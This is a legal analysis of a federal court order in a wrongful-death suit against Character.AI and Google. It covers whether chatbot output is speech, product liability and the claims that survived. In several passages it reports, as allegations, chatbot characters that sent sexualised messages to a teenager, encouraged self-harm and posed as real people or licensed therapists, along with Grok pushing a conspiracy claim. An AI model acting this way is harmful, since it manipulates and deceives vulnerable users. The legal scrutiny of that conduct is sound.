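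In the first example, people decide which message they dislike and a machine finds it, while in the third, people choose the word "hateful" and a model determines what counts as hateful in each post. In this way, Barrett wrote, technology may "attenuate the connection" between removing a post and people's right to decide for themselves which ideas to express.

Barrett didn't answer her question about the AI tool or say how much human direction would be enough. Suppose the owners gave the tool ten pages of examples and had staff correct its mistakes for a month before launch. That is more direction than a single word but less than a list of banned messages, and her concurrence gives no way to tell whether it would be enough. This matters for Character Technologies because its engineers trained and tuned the model but did not write its sentences.

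All three of her examples also concern removing or ranking posts that other people wrote. She did not discuss text that an AI system writes itself, or a reader's right to receive it. AEI considered both differences good reasons not to rely on the concurrence in this case.

Barrett expected answers to come from lawsuits that bring out more facts about particular platforms. She wrote that those answers might "cast doubt on" a company's First Amendment claim or "vindicate" it, and that the analysis "is bound to be fact intensive" (U.S. Supreme Court).

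Conway wrote that Character.AI's output "appears more akin to" the doubtful kind of case than to the one Barrett thought was clearly protected. *AI and the First Amendment*, on the University of San Francisco's blog, summarises her concern as the possibility that AI-generated content may not reflect a human's expressive intent. But "appears" is cautious, and Barrett had left the doubtful cases open, so the comparison cannot settle whether chatbot output is protected speech.

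### What "not prepared" means

Conway states her conclusion in the heading of this part of the order, which Goldman reproduced in full. The court is "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage".

The judge left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, and that was enough to defeat the motion. If she had held that it was speech, the First Amendment would have covered it, and she would then have considered whether it was protected. A holding that it was not speech would have ended the defence unless a higher court revived it.

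Another passage in the order supports this reading. Garcia claimed that the defendants had unfairly profited from Sewell's data, and they could answer that he had received access to the app in return. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared at this stage" to say that what he received was "adequate". She left open whether he received too little, and the same phrase should be read the same way in the passage about speech.

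Because of the refusal, Garcia's claims moved on to discovery without passing any First Amendment test, and the company had to defend itself for the time being as if it sold a product with no connection to speech. CDT and EFF had this in mind when they objected to the court's "conclusion" that the output "did not merit First Amendment review". Becca Branum, who works on free expression at CDT, was closer to the order's wording when she told Bloomberg Government that the order was a "punt".

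Lawyers on both sides had reasons to describe the order as more definite than it is. FIRE, CDT and EFF wrote their briefs to support an immediate appeal, which requires an important question of law for the higher court to answer. A question that the judge had only postponed would have been weak grounds for one. Conway refused the appeal that July, as reported in MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). FIRE began its brief accurately, with the court's "refusal to hold" that the output is protected speech, but it later warned of the consequences of "holding that LLM output is not speech". On the other side, Matthew Bergman, a plaintiff's lawyer with similar suits to bring, had reason to want such a holding. He told Courthouse News that this was "the first time a court has ruled that AI chat is not speech".

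The company's spokesperson was more careful than either, saying that the court "was not ready to rule on all of Character.AI's arguments at this stage". That description served the company's interest, but it also matches what Conway wrote.

Several factual and legal questions therefore remained for later in the case. The factual questions included what the engineers had rewarded during training, what standing instructions they had given the model, and how much a user's description of a character shaped its replies. On the law, Conway had not decided whether readers have a right to receive text that no person wrote. She also did not need to decide whether the messages about sex or suicide would lose protection if the First Amendment covered them, or how strict a test Garcia's claims would then have to pass.

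### When the app counts as a product

Character Technologies also argued that Garcia's strict liability claims failed under Florida law because its app was a service made up of ideas and content, not a product.

Conway accepted part of this argument. She wrote that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or expressions as products, and that they have "split on whether virtual platforms, such as social media sites, are products". She ruled that Character.AI is a product for Garcia's claims "so far as" they arise from defects in the app, not from the ideas or expressions within it.

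Courts treat ordinary books in much the same way. A reader who falls ill from toxic dye on a cookbook's cover can sue the publisher over a defective product, but if a bad recipe caused the illness, most courts would not treat the recipe as a product.

The alleged defects that Conway listed on page 35, as summarised by Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, were these:

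- The company programmed the characters to use human mannerisms.
- It did not confirm users' ages.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.
- The app had no proper way to report problems.

Conway acknowledged that the conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell. But she reasoned on pages 35 and 36 that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". For example, if the company had checked users' ages, a 14-year-old might never have chatted with the Daenerys character.

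The missing age checks are clearly a matter of design, and the message urging Sewell to "come home" is clearly expression. The human mannerisms are much harder to classify. Conway counted them among the design defects, but at this stage she was reading the complaint in Garcia's favour. Had the case gone to trial, Garcia would have had to show which defects caused the death, and the company would have argued that the mannerisms were expression.

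The sentence Goldman quotes from the ruling states that Character.AI is a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, without the qualifier "at this stage". Dobson Santiago therefore slightly understates the ruling when she writes that Conway treated the app as a product for these claims "without holding that it is one". But the ruling applies only to Garcia's claims, and only to defects in design. It doesn't decide whether any other chatbot is a product, or whether a chatbot's sentences can ever be one.

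The ruling also doesn't decide whether the chatbot's output is speech. Conway could have found that it was and still let Garcia sue over the missing age checks, although the company would then have argued that the First Amendment limits those claims too.

### Google, Alphabet and the founders

Google argued that it had not put any part of its own into the app. Conway allowed Garcia to pursue it in two ways.

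First, Google could be liable as the maker of a component. A component maker can be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product, and if this made the product defective and caused the harm. On pages 18 and 19, Conway relied on Garcia's allegations that the model began at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that it gave the startup access to its cloud infrastructure. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her description of this as a "considerable level of involvement" that Google "is alleged to have had".

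Garcia's other theory against Google was aiding and abetting, which requires that Google knew of the wrong and gave substantial help. Conway pointed to concerns that Google's employees allegedly raised before the founders left, including that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to text from an LLM. She thought these concerns could support "a plausible inference" that Google actually knew the startup was distributing a defective product. As Goldman observed, Conway could not yet consider evidence that either company had since fixed the problem.

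Conway relied on Google's cloud services for the question of substantial help. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) supported Google's position. In that case, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack just by letting the group behind it use their platforms like anyone else. Conway distinguished the case on page 24 because Google's services were available only to "highly sophisticated parties" and "catered to fit Character Technologies' specific needs".

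NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology trade groups, objected that this described any business customer that configures publicly available cloud tools. They feared that firms handling payments or website traffic could face similar suits. They may be right about what Google supplied, and discovery would have shown whether Google had done more for Character Technologies than for its other customers.

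Conway dismissed the claims against Alphabet, according to Legal Newsline and MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). Briefs that outside groups filed in June still named Alphabet in the caption, so the caption is not a reliable way to tell who was still in the case.

She denied the founders' motions. The Center for Humane Technology, which worked with Garcia's lawyers, announced that the claims against both men would go forward.

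### The result for each claim

Conway completely dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. She wrote that none of the alleged conduct "rises to the type of outrageous conduct" that the claim requires. She also reasoned that the defendants had directed any such conduct at Sewell, not at his mother.

On negligence, Conway found that the defendants had created "a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control that risk. By contrast, the suits over Ozzy Osbourne's songs (*McCollum*) and violent games (*James*) failed partly because the judges thought nobody could have foreseen the deaths.

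Conway left other points for later. The claim for negligence per se relied on a Florida law about live simulated sex online with a minor. She said both sides had offered only "conclusory statements" on whether a text conversation can count as that, and she let the claim continue.

The deceptive-practices claim rested on characters that insisted they were real people, and on others with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Some of these advertised expertise in treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Goldman thinks these were part of the app's content, closer to gameplay than marketing. Conway let the claim continue, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) also reported.

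The table follows the counts in Garcia's first complaint. Conway ruled on the amended version of November 2024.

| Claim or defendant | Outcome | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | Continues | Only for defects in the app's design |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | Continues | Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers |
| Negligence (warnings and design) | Continues | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk |
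| Negligence per se | Continues | Open whether text chats can be simulated sex under the Florida law |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | Conduct not outrageous enough, and not directed at Garcia |
| Unjust enrichment | Continues | Open whether access to the app was an adequate return for Sewell's data |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Continues | Characters posed as real people or licensed therapists |
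| Wrongful death | Continues | Depends on proving one of the wrongs above |
| Survivor action, loss of consortium | Continue | Law360 reported that emotional distress was the only claim to fail |
| Character Technologies | Remains a defendant | Its First Amendment defence is still available later |
| Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas | Remain defendants | One of them tried again to get out from August 2025 |
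| Google | Remains a defendant | As a component maker and for aiding and abetting |
| Alphabet | Dismissed | No claims against it remain |

"Continues" means only that the claim survived the motion to dismiss.

### A checklist for reading the order

Many short accounts of the order go wrong, often in the headline above an accurate summary. Four checks catch most of the mistakes.

1. Check whose rights the account is about. AM 590 The Answer ran Payne's wire story under a headline about a judge rejecting the idea that chatbots "have free speech rights", and Akin wrote in its headline that the court had denied "free speech rights" to a chatbot. Footnote 8 does say that the chatbot has no rights, but the defendants never argued that it did. A reader could easily conclude from these headlines that nobody's free speech was at stake. The passage to cite against that is Conway's ruling that the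 company can assert "the First Amendment rights of its Users". Both outlets reported that ruling correctly further down.

2. Check whether Conway held something or declined to hold it. Courthouse News reported that she had said LLMs "are not speech", then quoted her as "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech, which is a different statement. (The dispute was also about the output, and not about the model itself.) The section heading, with its words "at this stage", refutes the claim that she ruled the output is not speech. It equally refutes the report's opening line, that the company "cannot use a free speech defense". The company had lost its motion to dismiss and could raise the defence again.

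3. Check which body of law the word "product" comes from. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, headed its account *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). This turns two separate questions into a choice between two answers. Conway's ruling on product liability applies to defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", so it leaves out the very thing that the speech question is about. An app can be a product under Florida law and still produce speech under the First Amendment.

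4. Check whether a statement of fact is really an allegation. Conway did not find that Google knew the app was defective or that its design killed Sewell. She found that Garcia's allegations made a "plausible inference" of Google's knowledge possible, and she wrote of "alleged" design defects. An account that leaves out those words reports Garcia's complaint as if a court had confirmed it.

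## Testing the court's reasoning

The day after Conway issued the order, Jane Bambauer, who teaches First Amendment and tort law at the University of Florida, criticised it in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a guest post on a legal blog. Like many later critics, she thought Conway should have recognised the output as speech. Aswad (2026) writes in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* that some scholars would protect AI output, at least because users have rights to receive information and to create their own speech, while others would not. Scholars also disagree about whether the companies that build the models have their own rights in the output.

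Conway left open whether the chatbot's output is speech, but some critics argue as if she had ruled that it is not. Their arguments still matter, because a judge who takes up the question will have to answer them.

### Are the developers speaking?

CDT and EFF begin their account of developers' expression with ELIZA, a simple early chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum programmed to look for keywords and answer by rule. If a user mentioned "my mother", ELIZA asked about other family members, and if a user mentioned "my father", it asked more about him. Weizenbaum couldn't foresee every reply, because ELIZA often quoted users' own words, but he had written the rules that produced the replies.

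CDT and EFF argue that modern developers do much the same thing, with more people involved and less certainty about the result. For example, a company could tell its human raters to reward replies that criticise abortion and mark down replies that explain how to get one. Their best example is Grok, the chatbot on X, which reportedly kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked unrelated questions. CDT and EFF say it did so because programmers had instructed it to.

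FIRE found support in Garcia's own complaint. Her lawyers wrote that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" all the characters, and they referred to "what they said to Sewell" through the app. A judge has to accept a complaint's facts at this stage, so Garcia seems to have supplied the human speaker that Conway was missing. But a company can control a machine without expressing anything through it, as the maker of a thermostat does when it controls when the heating comes on.

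The usual reply to the developers' argument, made by Stanger and Schneier (2026) in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, is that no person at the company wrote, read or chose a chatbot's words before they reached the user. Stanger and Schneier also accuse AI companies of claiming the words as speech when a state regulates them and disowning them when they cause harm. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, told a federal court in Colorado in 2026 that every choice in building Grok is an expressive act. The summer before, after Grok praised Hitler, the company had blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model. The contrast is embarrassing, but it doesn't settle whether the output is speech, because companies can also be inconsistent about things that are speech.

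Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives a fuller version of the reply in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that people who communicate through software start with something to say and then work to make the software convey it. His example is the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state. The game can include some random events, but if they suggested that the regime was wise and humane, its creator would have failed to get the message across.

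LLM developers, by contrast, want a system that can talk about anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have nothing to say. Salib thinks human ratings don't change this, because they teach a model values rather than messages. A mother who raises her child to be kind is not speaking when the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", and she may not like Aunt Jennifer herself.

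This argument fits a general assistant better than it fits Character.AI. Character Technologies offered conversation in character, and a Daenerys chatbot that kept returning to the corn rootworm would have failed at that, much as an off-message border agent would fail at the job. Salib may also be asking too much by looking for a particular message. In *Hurley*, the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a parade without requiring one, and FIRE argues that choosing training material resembles choosing who may march. Eugene Volokh, writing in Lawfare, compares AI companies to publishers who set a newspaper's editorial direction and leave the writing to reporters. Both comparisons are weakened by the fact that the marchers and reporters were people who meant something, so the organiser or publisher was adding a choice to expression that already existed.

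Other scholars go further than Salib. Lawfare summarises several, including Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, who say that machine output lacks "speech certainty". On this view, as CJR explains it, words count as speech only if the speaker is aware of their content while producing them. That test would exclude the output of every system trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model to reduce its errors. It seems too strict, because a court would still protect a poem whose author drew the words from a hat without knowing what the next line would be.

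Most of these theories don't clearly distinguish the Grok example from the message urging Sewell to "come home." According to CDT and EFF, somebody at Musk's company decided to push a claim about South Africa, but nobody at Character Technologies decided that Daenerys should send Sewell that message. Developers' choices can therefore make some output their expression, and a court can't tell how much without knowing what the developers did.

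In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) argues that courts should answer this question with evidence of how much of the training data people wrote, whether the system operates without human instruction, and whether users' prompts shape the results. Mwafulirwa expects the evidence to favour protection for today's chatbots because the human link to their output "remains unbroken". But tracing words back to people proves little on its own, since the parrot in Garcia's argument also learned its words from people. The call for evidence still supports Conway's decision to wait, and it is hard to fault her for not accepting an argument about developers' expression that the company chose not to make.

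### Is a reader enough?

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Lemley, Henderson and Volokh, 2023) says the creators of AI programs may have rights in the output, but puts more weight on users' rights to speak and to listen.

The right to speak matters most when people ask a chatbot for words they will use as their own, and it fits Sewell's conversations poorly. FIRE calls a chatbot's output "collaborative" because the user's prompts steer it, but steering a conversation doesn't make someone the author of the other half. In Salib's example, Amber challenges her friend Betty to write a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the haiku is Betty's. If FIRE were right, Sewell would be part author of the messages his mother blamed for his death.

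The right to listen doesn't depend on who the author is. Dobson Santiago would have courts ask whether what reached the user carried meaning, rather than whether the machine spoke. The messages on Sewell's screen obviously carried meaning. Her approach also has a practical advantage, since the answer would not change every time a company released a more sophisticated model.

But many products produce words that carry meaning, including a satnav that directs a driver onto a closed bridge, a talking toy and the display on an insulin pump. If a user's right to receive those words triggered strict constitutional review, manufacturers could add a screen to a product and then fight ordinary safety rules on free-speech grounds. Dobson Santiago takes this danger seriously and cites two scholars whose writing on free-speech law predates the case. Genevieve Lakier argues that the modern First Amendment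 has a "Lochner problem". In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and the case's name has become shorthand for judges using the Constitution to undo economic regulation. Jack Balkin asks whether companies can escape regulation by presenting their products as First Amendment activity.

They had reason to worry, because in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling records of which drugs doctors prescribed or using those records for marketing. Vermont defended the law as a privacy protection, but the Court treated it as a burden on speech.

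Dan Burk, another scholar whom Volokh discusses in Lawfare, compares AI output to patterns in clouds and the sound people hear in a seashell. People can find meaning in a cloud, but nobody would say that a law against cloud seeding violated their right to receive that meaning. The comparison is unfair to chatbots in one respect, because readers don't have to imagine a meaning for "come home"; they understand it as they would any other English sentence. Still, Burk shows that defending a listener's right requires explaining what is worth protecting beyond the fact that somebody made sense of the output.

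Salib accepts that listeners have rights, but argues that these rights are weak when no protected speaker is involved. His main case is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to let into the country. He had no First Amendment right to enter and speak, and the academics' wish to hear him did not defeat the government's reason for keeping him out. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), journalists also lost their challenge to a California rule against face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners, after the state explained that press attention had turned some inmates into celebrities and caused disciplinary trouble.

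Salib concludes that the government may regulate AI output if it has a legitimate reason that is not a pretext. His two cases concern immigration and prisons, areas in which judges usually defer to the government, and the scholar Cass Sunstein reads *Kleindienst* as an immigration case for that reason. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court prevented the deportation of a foreign union organiser who had free-speech rights because he was already living in the United States. That is a good answer about *Kleindienst*, but *Lamont* remains a difficulty because the Court ruled for the reader, and Salib has to explain it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves.

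CDT and EFF read the same precedents more generously. They cite *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said a listener must have a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker" to sue. They say a chatbot user always has such a connection to the speaker "or information". They added "or information" to the Court's wording, and in doing so they skip over the disputed point.

The listener's argument is probably enough for the First Amendment to cover chatbot output. Salib thinks the First Amendment applies to AI output in this weaker form, despite the title of his article. The disagreement is then mostly about how strict the test should be. Garcia's lawyers suggested something close to a middle course by asking Conway to apply intermediate scrutiny if the output was speech. She didn't reach that request because she stopped at the question of whether the output was speech.

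### A listener's right and a speaker's test

Dobson Santiago found it odd that Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive speech but would not yet say that the chatbot's output was speech.

The court could let Character Technologies assert its users' First Amendment rights without accepting that chatbot output is speech, because third-party standing settles only who may make an argument. If customs officers seized a shipment of crates, a bookseller might sue on behalf of the customers who ordered them. The judge could let the bookseller speak for the customers and still reject the First Amendment claim after finding that the crates contained soap, not books.

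The problem is how Conway decided whether the output was expressive. After recognising users' right to receive speech, she applied a test built around a speaker's intent and drew on a concurrence about platforms' choices. Clay Calvert, writing for AEI, found this odd because the case concerned that right and not anyone's editorial rights. FIRE made a similar complaint in a footnote, arguing that the intent test only makes sense from the communicator's perspective.

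They are right that the two parts fit badly together. If the right belongs to readers, what matters is the text they received, and the complaint quoted that text at length. Months of discovery into how engineers trained the model would add very little. Waiting for more facts makes sense only if a human speaker matters, and the order doesn't explain why one should matter to a claim based on readers' rights. Conway could have pointed out that *Virginia Pharmacy* refers to a "willing speaker" and that no Supreme Court case had protected readers of text that nobody wrote. Her caution was therefore reasonable under existing law, but she gave little explanation for it.

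Bambauer thought the order was inconsistent in a different way. In the product liability section, Conway let Garcia's claims proceed if they arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Bambauer took this to show that the judge herself couldn't avoid calling the output expression. She read too much into the phrase. The app also contained a lot of text written by people, such as the greetings and descriptions that creators gave their characters, and Conway was setting the limits of a product claim in that passage.

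Bambauer criticised Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, in which Barrett wondered whether the First Amendment treats an algorithm differently if it just gives users what it predicts they will like. Bambauer answered that Disney may make a superhero film mainly or entirely because audiences will pay for it. Disney would choose the story, dialogue and costumes to maximise profits if it could, and the film would still be speech. She added that it is hard to think of anything more expressive than words written to answer a listener's own questions.

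The film is a good counterexample to the view that pleasing an audience makes a work less expressive. It is a weaker answer to Barrett's concern about whether a person had made the choice at all, because Disney still employs people to write the dialogue.

FIRE objected that Barrett was writing only for herself, about facts that were not before the Court, and that she had said only that the answer "might" be different. Those points are correct, but Conway made only modest use of the concurrence, calling it "instructive" and treating the question Barrett left open as a reason to leave the question in *Garcia* open. Other justices also saw the problem. Stanger and Schneier note that the majority in *Moody* set aside the case of an algorithm that responds only to users' preferences.

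Barrett's concurrence does much less to explain why Conway placed Character.AI closer to its doubtful examples than to its protected one. Those examples, as Calvert objected, concern other people's posts, and the posts are speech whether or not sorting them is. The lack of a human author would have been a better reason to doubt that the chatbot's own replies were speech than an analogy to content moderation.

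### Could the government censor chatbots by viewpoint?

Volokh asked, as Bambauer reports, whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from criticising Governor Ron DeSantis if AI output had no First Amendment protection. Both think the answer must be no. EFF warns that the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. In their joint brief, CDT and EFF imagine a state that makes chatbots "teach the controversy" about evolution, or forbids them to write wedding vows for same-sex couples. FIRE asks whether officials could order every AI system to leave out the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black military pilots of the Second World War, when a student asks about integration in the armed forces. Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom, in an essay also called *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), tells readers to imagine their political enemies having power over chatbots.

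These examples are hard to dismiss, since more and more people learn about politics by asking a chatbot. Anyone who denies that chatbot output is speech has to explain what would stop such laws.

Salib argues that a listener's right, though weak, still rules out reasons that are not genuine. Protecting the governor from criticism is not a legitimate reason for a safety law. But *Kleindienst*, his leading case, involved a statute that barred people who advocated "the doctrines of world communism" from entering the country. Salib concedes that in another setting a court would probably treat that law as discriminating by viewpoint. The Supreme Court still upheld its use, so the test offers little reassurance to someone worried about political censorship.

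*R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) offers another possible safeguard. St. Paul had banned certain fighting words about race, religion and a few other subjects. Fighting words are unprotected, but the Supreme Court still struck the law down because a city may not choose which ones to ban based on their message. The Court added that a city can punish someone for burning a flag under a general ban on outdoor fires, but not under a law against dishonouring the flag. A court could apply the same reasoning to a ban on chatbots that criticise the governor, even if it considered the chatbot's output mere conduct. It is uncertain whether a court would do so, because the flag burner was a person with a message.

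*Kohls v. Bonta* shows how one court responded when a state regulated AI-made political content. A 2024 California law, AB 2839, let any recipient sue over certain "materially deceptive" digital media about candidates and elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law together with the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California issued an *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), which permanently barred California from enforcing the law against them.

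Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, which California has a compelling interest in protecting. But he wrote that free-speech principles "do not waver when technological changes occur". The law punished content that could harm a candidate and left flattering fakes alone, which is viewpoint discrimination. The law was also far from the narrowest solution, since the state could have targeted lies about when and where to vote. Parodists could escape liability by adding a label, but Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and the required text was so large it could fill the whole screen.

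FIRE had cited Mendez's earlier ruling in the case, from October 2024, as a sign that AI output is speech. If it were not, FIRE reasoned, California could ban AI systems from making deepfakes. This inference is weaker than it looks because Kohls and the other plaintiffs were people who wanted to mock politicians and used AI as one of their tools. Mendez did not have to consider text that no person had composed. His decision would protect someone who uses a chatbot to write a satirical speech, but a judge could follow it fully and still rule for Garcia.

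Garcia's lawsuit also differs from the laws in these examples because negligence law does not single out a political opinion. FIRE answers that a jury can punish ideas as effectively as a legislature, and that developers would respond by making their chatbots bland. That is a reason to supervise juries closely. The censorship examples are a stronger reason for courts never to rule outright that AI output is not speech, and Conway avoided doing so.

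### Sorting design from content

Conway let the product claims proceed only where they concerned the app's design. Bambauer disliked the free-speech part of the order but thought this part was correct and avoided the First Amendment defences that media companies usually raise. Calvert was more doubtful. In February 2025 he had described the case as a contest between "free speech" and "culpable conduct", and after the order he wrote that, however Garcia's lawyers framed it, the case was about whether a chatbot's words caused harm.

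Another federal judge had rejected a very similar distinction four weeks before Conway's order. In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, a mother sued Roblox and other companies over her son, who had started playing video games at six and allegedly became addicted. Judge April Perry in Illinois relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment to dismiss the claims against Roblox, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Apple, Roblox Shed Mom's Video Game Addiction Claims* (2025).

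*Section 230 and the First Amendment Curtail An Online Videogame Addiction Lawsuit*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes Perry's opinion at length. Perry applied Section 230 to the games that Roblox's users had made and to the platform's social features, and the First Amendment to Roblox's own characters and other content. She wrote that calling this content "addictive" seemed to be another way of calling it engaging. The family argued that Roblox could fix the defects without changing any content, but Perry noted that the complaint used the word "content" 109 times. She compared the argument to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers and then claiming that moving a chapter heading doesn't change the book's content.

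She also rejected the argument that machines have no First Amendment rights. She reasoned that the First Amendment applied because people had developed the algorithms, which "generated words and images its human creators intended". FIRE quoted this passage against Conway, but the word "intended" limits its support for FIRE's argument. Roblox's designers had drawn the characters and chosen what players could buy, whereas nobody at Character Technologies intended the messages to Sewell in that sense. Perry's ruling is therefore a stronger precedent on design than on machine-written text. Even on design, she let the family amend its complaint, and Goldman, who admires the opinion, admits that other courts have let some claims about addictive platforms continue.

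One way to test Conway's distinction is to ask whether fixing the problem in each allegation would change what the chatbot says. The table applies this test to six allegations a family might make against a company like Character Technologies.

| Allegation | Likely remedy | Would the chatbot say anything different? |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Verify ages and keep minors out | No |
| No time limit | Lock the app after a set time each day | No, though the conversation stops |
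| Human-like persona | Remove the typing dots; stop the character from claiming to be human | Not for the dots; yes for the claims |
| No crisis referral | Show a helpline when a user mentions suicide | Not if the app shows a notice outside the chat; yes if the character must say it |
| Sexualised replies to a minor | Filter the replies or retrain the model | Yes |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Filter the replies or retrain the model | Yes |

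Under this test, the missing age check and time limit are design problems, while the sexualised replies and the encouragement of self-harm are content. The persona and the crisis referral could be either, depending on how engineers fix them. The result matches most people's intuitions and would give a judge a starting point.

### Where the line fails

An age check doesn't change what a chatbot says, but it restricts who may read it, which matters if the output is speech. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), decided a month after the order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check users' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the checks also burden adults, who have a right to the material. A chatbot can discuss homework and history as well as sex, so barring minors from it completely would be harder to justify. A compulsory helpline notice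 also raises a problem, because Mendez treated forced labels on satire as compelled speech. A short notice about suicide prevention is much easier to defend than a label that covers the screen, but a company could still challenge it in court.

Damages are a bigger problem for the test. Garcia sought money as well as changes to the app, and the money would have compensated her for what the conversations allegedly did to her son. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects, but a plaintiff could make a similar argument in almost any complaint about words. The parents of a teenager harmed by a film could say that the defect was the cinema's failure to check tickets, and the jury would still be deciding how much harm the film had done.

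A useful second test is therefore whether any of the claim would remain if the app were the same but the conversations were harmless. If Sewell had stayed up just as late talking to a chatbot about the corn rootworm, he might still have lost sleep and fallen behind at school. A claim about the missing time limit would survive, at least for those harms. A claim about the missing age check would mostly disappear, because a harmless conversation doesn't injure the child who gets into it. The age check counts as design under the first test, but the injury behind the claim comes from the content.

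Training makes it even harder to separate a chatbot's design from its content. Dobson Santiago observes that the two are separate in most products. A lawnmower without a blade guard is dangerous whatever is printed on it. But if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate and manipulative language, the defect is what the chatbot says. An engineer would fix it by changing the training data or the ratings, which sounds like a design change, but would check the fix by reading the chatbot's replies, which are content.

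Lawyers on both sides can exploit this. A plaintiff can call any bad reply a design defect, because the only way to change an LLM's replies is to change the system. A company can call any design feature expression, as Roblox successfully did, because almost everything in an app affects what the user experiences. Dobson Santiago also cites *A.M. v. Omegle.com* (2022), in which a court let a design claim proceed against a website that paired children with adult strangers for video chats. That court was applying Section 230, and the design was easier to separate from the speech because the site paired users before they said anything. On Character.AI, the company supplied the other side of Sewell's conversation instead of matching him with a stranger.

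Calling the app a product doesn't help either, because books and films are products too, as Barthold points out. Because a book has a physical form, courts can separate that form from the book's ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court rejected their claims against the publisher over the book's contents. The court distinguished earlier cases about faulty aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass. A pilot uses a chart as a tool, without considering what it expresses. The same chatbot can be used like a chart or read like a novel, but a companion chatbot is closer to the novel.

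### If Conway had called it speech

Several of the people who wanted Conway to hold that the First Amendment covers the output say Garcia would not automatically have lost under that ruling. Dobson Santiago writes that "coverage is not immunity." CDT and EFF wrote that coverage would not settle how strict the test should be or mean that chatbots never give rise to liability.

Doctors are the clearest example of speakers who can be liable for what they say. A patient can sue for malpractice if a doctor carelessly tells them to take the wrong dose, even though that advice is speech. The law allows the claim because the doctor owed a duty to that particular patient. Character Technologies was not Sewell's doctor, but some of its characters presented themselves as therapists. A court can treat chatbot output as speech covered by the First Amendment and still hold a company responsible for a fraudulent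 claim to be licensed.

Bambauer applies this kind of law to AI in *Negligent AI Speech*. She notes that people have always given bad advice and wrong information on a large scale, and that tort and free-speech principles developed in response. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, pairs her article with one by Nina Brown, who would apply product liability to false statements that chatbots make about people. Under a duty-based approach, a judge would ask what the company owed this user and what it could foresee, much as judges did in the cases about Ozzy Osbourne's songs and violent games.

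The answers could be different for a chatbot, because Sewell's age and his remarks about suicide were in the conversation itself. A judge could treat the output as speech, accept all those precedents, and still find this kind of harm foreseeable.

Most of the six allegations would probably come out much as they did under the order:

- Claims about age checks and time limits would face intermediate scrutiny, and a court would be unlikely to dismiss them before seeing any evidence.
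- The sexual conversations would be easier to sue over than other content, because states may keep some sexual material from minors. Garcia would have to show that the messages were explicit enough to count.
- A missing helpline notice would be a reasonable basis for a claim if the company could show the notice without rewriting the character's replies.
- The human-like persona would be the weakest ground. An actor who says "um" is giving a performance, and it is hard to see why a chatbot's "um" should be different once a court has called its output speech.

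Whether the output counts as speech matters most when a chatbot encourages self-harm. If the output isn't speech, Garcia needs to prove only carelessness and causation. If it is, she probably needs to prove more, and the incitement test is a bad fit. The law does sometimes punish people for such words. Stanger and Schneier mention a Massachusetts case from 2017, in which a court found a young woman guilty of manslaughter because she had pressed her boyfriend, in calls and messages, to kill himself. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 over her First Amendment objection. But she knew her boyfriend and how fragile he was, and she chose what to say to him.

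Salib warns that tests about a speaker's state of mind don't work well when no person composed the words. A court could ask about the company's state of mind instead. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state can punish someone for a threat if he was reckless about how others would understand it. By analogy, a company might be liable if it knew that its chatbot encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves and left it running unchanged. No court has adopted this rule for chatbots, and applying it would require evidence of what the company's staff had seen in testing and user complaints.

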